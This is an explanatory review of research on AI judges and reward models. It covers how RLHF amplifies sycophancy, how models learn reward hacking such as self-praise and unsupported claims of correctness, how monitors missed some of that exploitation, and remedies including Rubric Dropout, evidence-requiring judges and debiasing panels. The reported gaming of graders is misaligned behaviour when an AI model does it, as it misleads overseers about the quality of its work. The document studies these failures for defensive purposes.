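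A plain AI judge is poor at spotting excessive praise. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.70, so it would rate an excessive response as more excessive than an acceptable one in about 70% of pairs. Vennemeyer and colleagues' method reached 0.92, but they had fitted it to other labels by the same annotators. People don't fully agree on what is excessive. Agreement between two experienced schoolteachers was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45.

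### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward that favors agreement makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from a standard description of this kind of training, in which the model seeks a high reward without moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case,

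new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(*β* × reward),

where *β* is the strength of the training. Answers with higher rewards become more likely, and a larger *β* makes the change more extreme.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward for any answer that agrees is higher by *g* than the reward for any answer that corrects the user. The formula then simplifies to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × *e*^(*β* × *g*).

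With *β* = 2 and *g* = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree about 40% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 2.7%. The same biased reward therefore increases agreement much less when the model is already confident in the right answer.

In practice, rewards vary among answers that agree with the user and among answers that correct the user. Under weak training, whether the model agrees more or less often depends on which group has the higher average reward. Under strong training, the highest rewards matter more, so a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can make the model more sycophantic even if the average favors correction.

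Researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

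They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect depends on the balance between the two kinds of prompts. In the one comparison they report, a version trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

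Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may reward agreement with a false belief because they find it more supportive, or because they hold the same belief themselves. The second explanation could also apply to AI judges, which tend to give higher marks to models that share their mistakes. The team sees its results as support for replacing human ratings with explicit rules or AI oversight. But in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose flattery more often than either people or reward models did, so the replacement could make the problem worse.

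### How much sycophancy comes from the reward?

Sycophancy has sources other than a biased reward, which may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed a user's opinions, or was too accommodating in personal advice.

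After instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, each model was already at least 92% as sycophantic as it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

This evidence doesn't fully rule out that training against a grader encourages deference, because the three models learned directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate judge or reward model scoring new attempts. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then had an additional round of reinforcement learning. During that round, OLMo 3's rate of echoing users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, a larger rise than preference training caused in any of the nine comparisons.

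*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement, since a model should agree with a user who is right. In three sets of human preference data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this difference came from cases where the user's claim was valid. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. So the pressure to agree depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to do.

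The same team, at Meta, also tested whether training with a judge's rubric can make a model more agreeable. From 3,602 values, they picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic answers. They then trained one version of a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasized such values and another with rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 steps, the first version showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than the second.

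That effect is modest, given that the team chose values likely to cause it. Rubrics based on randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. For comparison, placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, without any training. However, the rubric result comes from a single 3-billion-parameter model, and larger models or longer training could produce a different effect.

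### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell whether a rising score reflects better answers or a bias in the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

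Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 1 and adds 0.2 to the score of any answer that includes self-praise. An answer with a true quality of 0.7 scores 0.7, but one with a true quality of 0.6 that ends with a claim to be thorough scores 0.8. The training method compares answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above average, so it reinforces the worse answer, including the self-praise. Suppose the share of answers with self-praise then rises from 10% to 90%, while average quality falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The average score rises from 0.67 to 0.78, and a developer who sees only the scores will think the model has improved.

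A bias distorts this kind of training only if it affects some answers' scores more than others. If a judge added 0.2 to every answer's score, the comparison would cancel the bonus. Random noise also tends to average out over many steps.

Wang and colleagues deliberately added known biases to the reward so that they could observe them. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on following instructions and answering medical questions, with bonuses for particular words, a fixed format, a warm closing tone, or self-praise. They mention sycophancy and self-certification as biases of real judges but did not add biases under those names. However, the self-praise included statements that the answer had met the user's needs, which is close to self-certification.

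The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step by which the bonus was noticeably inflating scores and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Bonus | Task | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
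|---|---|---|---|
| Warm tone | Medical | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 0.53 |

Self-praise took by far the longest to appear. An odds ratio of 0.53 means that if 20% of bad answers praised themselves, only about 12% of good ones would. Training toward good answers therefore discouraged self-praise at first. It did not discourage a warm tone, which was about equally common in good and bad medical answers. This difference plausibly explains the delay, but six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

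Self-praise also did the most damage to the model's main skills. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on the medical benchmark. Training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a benchmark for following instructions, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus.

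The bonus was very large, at half the range of the rubric score. Real judges' biases are probably smaller for most features, so models may take longer to exploit them. When the team varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 in some runs, models still took longer to adopt features that were less common in good answers.

The planted biases also made it possible to test monitors. An AI agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs found the exploitation in all six runs, usually close to the step where it began. Monitors that read a few examples at a time, along with the model's reasoning, missed it in three runs. A single self-satisfied closing line looks harmless, and the problem is clear only when similar lines appear in many answers.

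### Credit for claiming to be correct

Models can learn this behavior without a planted bias. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found an example in *OPD Before RL*, which compared ways to prepare small models for reinforcement learning with rubrics. On a set of science questions, one model learned to earn high scores by stating that its answer was complete and correct.

The model had first imitated answers from a larger teacher model, which could see the rubric for each question and was instructed to maximize the score without mentioning the rubric. The small model then went through reinforcement learning, in which the judge Qwen3-32B marked each criterion as met or not met. In one example, the small model was asked to derive a physics result. It claimed that its answer contained the full derivation and met the criteria, but it didn't supply the derivation, and the judge gave it full marks.

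By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for claims of this kind. The team had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each criterion about content. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing from the answer, was only a heading, or merely called for an answer.

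| Stage | Average score of all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| Stricter instructions, with quotations required | 0.422 |
| After checking the quotations | 0.404 |

The judge regraded only the flagged answers, so their average score must have fallen by about 0.57. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions rather than from checking the quotations. The judge received the warning about empty claims and the requirement to find a quotation together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

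The score of a second model, which the team had prepared differently, fell only slightly, from 0.894 to 0.889. But the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and the rest kept their original scores, so the small drop doesn't show that stricter grading leaves the scores of honest answers unchanged.

The team also graded answers to separate test questions with GPT-4o-mini, this time applying strict instructions to every answer. For the larger student, the two methods of preparation then scored 0.815 and 0.829 on science, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.404 and 0.889. The gap may have shrunk because the judge changed, or because the models were tested at an earlier point in training. Either way, the fall to 0.404 is good evidence that a judge can be badly fooled, but not a reliable estimate of how much worse this method usually is.

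The problem persisted in a separate run without the instruction to maximize the score, where the teacher was told only to write a complete answer using the rubric. During reinforcement learning, the student began describing what a good answer should contain instead of writing one. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers, though the rule can also catch legitimate advice. Stricter grading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

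Inflated scores also stop being useful for training. At step 600 of the run with claims of correctness, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the questions. The rubric scores for those questions provided no signal for favoring one answer over another, even if only one contained the derivation.

### Do models know they are addressing a grader?

These results involve three easily confused kinds of text. Flattery of the user compliments the person who asked the question. Self-praise describes the answer as thorough or correct. An appeal to the grader mentions the rubric, the score or the evaluation. The strict instructions for GPT-4o-mini in *OPD Before RL* list appeals to the grader and unsupported claims of correctness as separate problems.

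An appeal to the grader doesn't prove that a model is deliberately targeting the grader, even though an ordinary user has no rubric. A model can learn to write "this meets the criteria" without reasoning about who will read it, just as it learns to write "I hope this helps". The student in that study never saw the rubric. It may have picked up such statements from the teacher's answers, and training would then have reinforced them whenever the judge gave them credit.

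A model's reasoning can provide more direct evidence. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model showed grader awareness during training, meaning it reasoned about the grader or reward that would evaluate its work. This happened in most long coding episodes at the start of training, but in only about 5% of episodes in the environments used for alignment. Anthropic believes most of the flagged cases involved no gaming.

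That view is plausible for coding. Programs often have to pass tests that the programmer can't see, so it makes sense to ask what those tests might check. If a model decides that the grader will probably try an empty file and makes its program handle empty files properly, it has thought about the grader and written better code. The model would be gaming the test if it made the program recognize that one test and fail on every other empty file.

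Grader awareness is a poor measure of reward hacking, because many aware models may be doing honest work and a model that has picked up a rewarded habit may never mention the grader. Awareness still matters, because a model that understands how it is graded could deliberately look for weaknesses in the grading instead of finding them by trial and error. To find out whether a model does this, developers need to compare what it wrote about the grader with what it then did, and check whether its work also passes a different test.

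### Remedies built into training

#### Asking for evidence

Instructing the judge to ignore empty claims and quote its evidence is easy, and it removed about half of the inflated score in the science experiment. But Wang, Shi and colleagues tested this only on answers from models they had already trained, not on a model trained against the stricter judge from the start. A model trained that way might write better answers, or it might learn to include passages that look like evidence.

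A similar change can help a reward model. Sharma and colleagues started the conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The same reward model then picked less sycophantic answers. It still did much worse than a perfect selector, so part of the problem was that it couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

#### Changing what the model imitates first

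The second model in the science experiment, which rarely claimed to be correct, wrote its own answers instead of copying the teacher's. The teacher supplied probabilities for each next word based on what the model had written so far, and the model learned to match them. This method is called on-policy distillation, the "OPD" in the study's title.

The team suggests that copying whole answers may pass on the teacher's claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. That would fit the finding that most sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training. It also means a developer can reduce reward hacking without changing the judge, by making sure the model doesn't already make such claims when reinforcement learning starts.

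#### Rubric Dropout

If a rubric never changes, a trick that satisfies one of its criteria pays off at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made such tricks less reliable by ignoring a random selection of the criteria each time:

reward = total weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of the kept criteria.

All answers to the same question are scored on the same selection from the rubric, so they remain comparable. The selection changes at the next step, and the final evaluation uses the full rubric.

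The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and regularly had both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to separate test questions. In medical training without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A constant bias in the stronger judge would not explain why its score fell while the training judge's score rose.

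These results are for the largest model. The late score is the stronger judge's average over steps 400 to 600. A criterion counts as overclaimed if the training judge accepted it and the stronger judge did not.

| Subject | Criteria dropped | Peak score | Late score | Overclaimed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
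| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600 with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The benefit varied for smaller models, and the smallest gained nothing in medicine with half the criteria dropped. The largest model did slightly worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout. The team ran each condition once, so small differences may be due to chance.

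Similar criteria can weaken the method. Suppose three criteria express the same requirement in different words. If each has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time, so the requirement still counts 87.5% of the time. The team therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the requirement half the time. This improved the stronger judge's scores for every model size.

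The tricks in this study were mostly templates, such as repeated headings and placeholder lists that satisfied criteria about structure. Rubric Dropout would probably do less against claims of correctness. If it drops half of a rubric's 16 criteria at each step, a template that satisfies one criterion earns credit in only half the steps, but a claim that persuades the judge to accept all 16 earns full credit whichever eight remain. Nobody has tested this, but it suggests that dropout would need to be combined with a judge that requires evidence.

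#### Penalties and rules against praise

A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that would keep training from increasing such agreement. In the simple example above, where agreement earned an extra 0.5, the penalty is exactly 0.5. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it in practice. The penalty also requires a reliable way to tell that the user's belief is false and that the model is agreeing with it. A model in training might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

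Retraining the reward model can also overcorrect. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers from existing preference data, made the rejected answer more flattering, and trained reward models to prefer the other answer. They did the same for vagueness, jargon and other features. Averaged across features, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for flattery it rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap.

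According to Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), the model judged its own answers during reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks. Its rubrics prohibited answers from opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and from explaining why they were good or how well they fulfilled the request.

Such rules are much easier to apply than a judgment about whether praise is excessive, which GPT-5.4 made poorly, because the grader only has to check whether an answer opens with a compliment. But a model can follow them and still flatter the user later in the answer or agree with a false belief. Moonshot also warns that because its rubrics discourage hedging and disclaimers, they may favor answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous. A model trained this way could flatter less and still score higher because judges tend to trust confident answers.

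## Ways to make AI graders fairer

Rubric Dropout and evidence checks limit what a model can gain from a grader's weaknesses during training. Other remedies are meant to make the grader's verdicts fairer by hiding who wrote an answer, changing the grader's task, correcting its scores, or changing the grader itself.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Removing author labels is easy and prevents the bias that labels cause. Without labels, the judges that Chae and colleagues tested showed almost no self-preference. A judge may still recognize its own writing, even in a new conversation, so some researchers have tried to disguise that writing.

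#### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used 2,086 multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option, gave a short reason, and later judged its answer against another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. They discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the two answers.

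An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and the judge compared the pair again. These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Picked the rival's correct answer, before | After | Change in self-recognition | Change in accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −1.2 points | −0.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | −1.1 points | +2.3% |
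| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | −3.3 points | +2.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | −3.3 points | +0.1% |

The change helped a little, but three of the four judges still preferred their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The change can also make a judge reject its own correct answers. Accuracy on all questions rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which strongly preferred its own wrong answers.

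Mahbub and Feng believe that the synonyms work by making the author harder to recognize. Judges reacted much more to new words in their own answers than in other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples. But Mistral Small improved the most even though its self-recognition barely changed. Synonyms also make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so a preference for familiar text could explain the results too.

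Some of these judges may have had no self-preference to remove. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their stand-in control to the same kind of test, only Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers to a stand-in's, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B preferred the stand-in's.

Restyling code gave similarly mixed results. An outside model rewrote programs in a different style without changing what they did. When the grader's own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, accuracy rose from 39% to 50% for Llama-3.3-70B but stayed at 37% for Llama-3.1-70B.

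#### Why paraphrasing backfired

Removing every difference in style can increase a judge's bias toward its own answers, even if changing two words reduces it. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judges then identified their own answers more often and preferred their own wrong answers more strongly.

This is probably because the answers still reached different conclusions. Suppose the judge wrote that a character left home out of fear, and its rival correctly wrote that she left out of loyalty. Paraphrasing the rival's answer doesn't change its conclusion, and the judge still gives fear as the reason. When asked which answer is its own, the judge can pick the one that matches its own conclusion, so a higher self-recognition score here doesn't show that it recognized its writing.

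Belief isn't the whole explanation either. In another test, the researchers paired the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the rival. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option. They may have favored the familiar style or written better reasons than their rivals.

### Changing the judging task

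#### Measuring bias without human labels

A developer who wants to know whether a new task reduces bias first needs a way to measure it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, did this without human labels by comparing answers of roughly equal quality:

1. Twenty models answered 100 questions. Two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the team averaged the scores.
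2. The team treated two answers to the same question as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points.
3. Each model compared its own answer with equal answers by other models, in both orders. The team counted how often it chose its own both times.
4. For a baseline, each model compared equal answers by two other models. The team picked one of the two in advance and counted how often the judge chose it both times.

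The bias is the rate in step 3 minus the rate in step 4.

Over many pairs of similarly scored answers, a fair judge should choose its own answer about as often as any other. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking were asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Both suggested soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time and the baseline answer 43.4% of the time, a bias of 30.7 percentage points.

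Scoring the 2,000 answers cost $77.81, not counting the roughly 25,000 comparisons in step 3, each run twice. The team estimates that paying three people to rate each answer would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

The method only approximately identifies answers of equal quality. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and their groups matched the method's classification for 79.8% of pairs, many of them close calls. But the two outside judges differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal.

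The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues suggest. It is about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, because the answer picked in advance could be either of the two. Subtracting it adjusts for inconsistent judging but not for the judge's tastes. A judge that both likes and writes numbered lists would appear biased even if it didn't favor answers because they were its own.

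#### Capable judges can still be biased

The team also tested whether each model could pick the better of two answers, using 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen of the 20 models did so at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favored their own answers by more than 8 points, four favored other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

LongCat was both the most accurate judge, at 87%, and the most biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly as accurate, at 84%, but favored other models' answers by 22.9 points. A judge that does well on easy comparisons can therefore still be biased on close ones. Yang and colleagues call the six self-favoring models "Machiavellian Judges", but the experiment measured only the models' choices and provides no evidence of a strategy.

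Some of the other results look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did little better than chance on the easy pairs, which is surprising for such strong models. The prompt required a one-letter reply, which may not have suited models that reason at length. The breakdown by question type is also inconsistent with the overall results. One Qwen3 model has a bias of 34 to 54 points on types that make up 86% of the questions, but its overall bias is only 12.4 points.

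#### Five small verdicts instead of one

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues have the judge compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins the most comparisons wins overall. They reason that a familiar style can easily improve a judge's general impression but is less likely to decide five specific comparisons.

Across four biased models, this reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. Much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The other three must have improved by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the team calculated the 31.5%. The judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers, but the longer verdicts cost more to produce.

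The majority vote gives accuracy no more weight than clarity, so a wrong answer could win the vote through depth, logic and clarity despite losing on accuracy and relevance. Developers could prevent this on factual questions by having the more accurate answer win.

#### Reasons before scores

Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving its verdict is a simpler change, but it doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it sometimes increased the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues also found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models tended to show more self-preference after reasoning.

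It may still make scores more accurate. A language model writes one token at a time, so a judge that starts with a score can use its explanation only to justify that score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tested the order with a judge that rated the quality of 54 collections of code from 1 to 5:

| Judge's prompt | Exact matches with the reference score | Average error |
|---|---|---|
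| Original rubric | 25 of 54 | 0.67 points |
| After four rounds of rewriting | 23 of 54 | 0.72 points |
| Rewritten rubric, with reasons before the score | 28 of 54 | 0.57 points |

The rewritten rubric added stricter definitions, score limits for known defects, and steps for checking the code, none of which helped. Changing the order produced five more exact matches than the rewritten rubric and three more than the original. The judge came from a family of frontier models released in 2026, but the evidence is thin because engineers scored only 15 of the 54 collections, and a model calibrated to their scores rated the rest. The test also didn't measure self-preference.

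Some of the judge's mistakes were errors of judgment, which more careful reading might not fix. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained exposed passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi concludes that fixed, programmed checks should be able to overrule a judge's approval.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests two other prompts on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4. One warns the judge about a particular bias. The other adds a second round of judging, in which the judge examines its first verdict for bias and decides again. Warnings alone may not be enough, since a warning corrected none of Llama-3.1-8B's biased votes in the steering experiment described below.

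### Correcting the scores

#### Subtracting the bias

If developers know how much a judge overrates its own answers, they can subtract that amount from its scores. *Play Favorites* estimates it by regression, which finds the line that best relates the judge's scores to reference scores from people. In simplified form,

judge's score = *β* × reference score + *γ* × own,

where "own" is 1 for the judge's own answers and 0 for all others. *β* measures how closely the judge follows the reference, and *γ* is the bonus it gives itself.

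Suppose *β* is 0.8, *γ* is 0.25, and people score both the judge's answer and a rival's at 0.5. The judge gives the rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its own 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65. Subtracting 0.25 from the score it gave its own answer makes the two equal again. The full version also accounts for the judge's strictness, the quality being rated, and any bonus for related models.

The study covered 5,364 answers by nine models, and three people rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated themselves by roughly 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is small, but the models' average scores mostly fell between 0.9 and 1, and a gap of 0.02 could decide which of these two models ranked higher.

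The correction depends on accurate reference scores. If human ratings are noisy, they may miss part of the judge's real advantage, and the regression will count that part as bias. The bias also varied by task and criterion, so a correction estimated on summaries might not suit open questions. Developers would need new reference scores for each use, the expense that AI judges are supposed to avoid.

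#### Moving judges toward agreement

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, avoid human ratings by using the average of many judges as the target. Their method adjusts Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. After each comparison,

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how much one comparison counts.

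In UDA, a small neural network sets *K* and softens the result based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the answer the judge would have written. Suppose two models have equal ratings, so the expected result is 0.5. With a *K* of 32, a win adds 16 points. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network might lower *K* to 10 and the result from 1 to 0.7, so the win adds only 2 points. Training adjusts the network to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges.

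The team trained it with ten models that served as both judges and contestants, then tested it on 100 new questions with human ratings:

| Method | Spread of ratings between judges | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Elo | 194 points | 0.65 |
| UDA | 71 points | 0.81 |
| UDA without information about the judge's own answer | 66 points | 0.51 |

In the last row, the judges agreed with one another most closely, but their ratings matched people's less well than if the team had done nothing. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". They acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as favoring long answers, UDA may reinforce it.

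Averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings did better than UDA, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore most useful to developers who can run many judges once, for training, but want to use a single judge afterward.

### Using several judges

Averaging judges' scores works well against a bias that only one judge has. Suppose one of nine judges adds 0.9 points to its own answer and the other eight are fair. The panel's average is 0.1 points too high, and excluding the graded model from the panel removes that error. But if all nine judges add 0.3 points to any answer that sounds AI-written, the average is still 0.3 points too high.

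Because models make many of the same mistakes, a panel also contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority view of 100 people served as the answer key for each of the 1,000 pairs. Kohli then calculated

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors).

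The correlation between judges averaged 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

On the first set of questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer without an answer key can't know which judge is best. It was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by 4.5 points on average.

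Choosing more varied judges may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were worth about 3.5 independent judges, and that using different families, prompt styles or training runs did not eliminate their shared errors. Both studies measured accuracy rather than self-preference, so neither shows how much a panel reduces favoritism.

### Changing a judge's activations

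Developers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the bias there. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to self-preference. Their simpler method calculates

steering vector = average activations for unbiased verdicts − average activations for biased verdicts.

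Adding a small multiple of this vector to the activations should push the judge toward unbiased verdicts. The other method starts with a vector and repeatedly adjusts it to make the desired verdicts more likely.

The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a majority vote of three outside models determined which summary deserved to win. The table compares fine-tuning, which retrains the judge on examples of good verdicts, with the vectors derived from prompts that hid the author. An ideal remedy would reverse all of the judge's undeserved verdicts and leave the rest unchanged.

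| Method | Undeserved votes for itself reversed | Deserved votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for the rival reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Adjusted vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The averaged vector reversed nearly all of the judge's votes for itself, deserved or not, so it mostly replaced the judge's bias toward itself with a bias against itself. The adjusted vector can also do more harm than good. Suppose a judge casts 30 undeserved votes for itself, 40 deserved ones, and 30 correct votes for its rival. The adjusted vector would correct about 29 votes and spoil about 34, while fine-tuning would correct about 15 and spoil about 7.

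Roytburg and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later warned that remedies based on uncorrected measurements may target the wrong thing. Their stand-in control found no excess self-preference on news summaries, the same kind of task. If Llama's undeserved votes were also mostly guesses, the vectors would have had little real self-preference to isolate.

### Comparing the remedies

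| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Effect in tests | Main cost | Tested on 2026 frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove author labels | Reaction to a name or label | Avoids a gap of 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 | None | Yes |
| Replace two words | Recognition or familiar wording | 3 to 7 points more accurate on the judge's own wrong answers, for four judges | Less accurate overall for some judges | No |
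| Five separate comparisons | General impressions | 31.5% less bias on average | Longer verdicts | No |
| Reasons before the score | Early commitment to a score | 5 more exact matches out of 54 | Little | Yes, but not for self-preference |
| Subtract the estimated bias | A steady bonus for own or related answers | Removes the average bonus if the estimate is right | Reference scores for each use | No |
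| UDA | Differences between judges | Correlation with people up from 0.65 to 0.81 | Many judges for training | No |
| Panel of judges | One judge's errors or favoritism | 4.5 points above the average judge, 0.2 above the best | One run per judge | Not by Kohli |
| Steering vector | A pattern in the activations | Up to 97% of undeserved votes reversed | Many correct votes reversed, and access to the model's internals | No |

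The effects in the table aren't directly comparable, because each study used its own judges, tasks and measure of bias. The simplest precautions are still easy to choose: removing labels, grading in a new conversation, asking for reasons before the grade, and not letting a model grade its own work if another capable judge is available. A panel is worth the extra work mainly when nobody knows which judge is best.

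These remedies help much less when a judge mistakes a false answer for a correct one, especially if other judges make the same mistake. The judge then needs new evidence, such as the result of running the code, a reliable reference answer, or an objection from a critic that can spot errors the judge misses.
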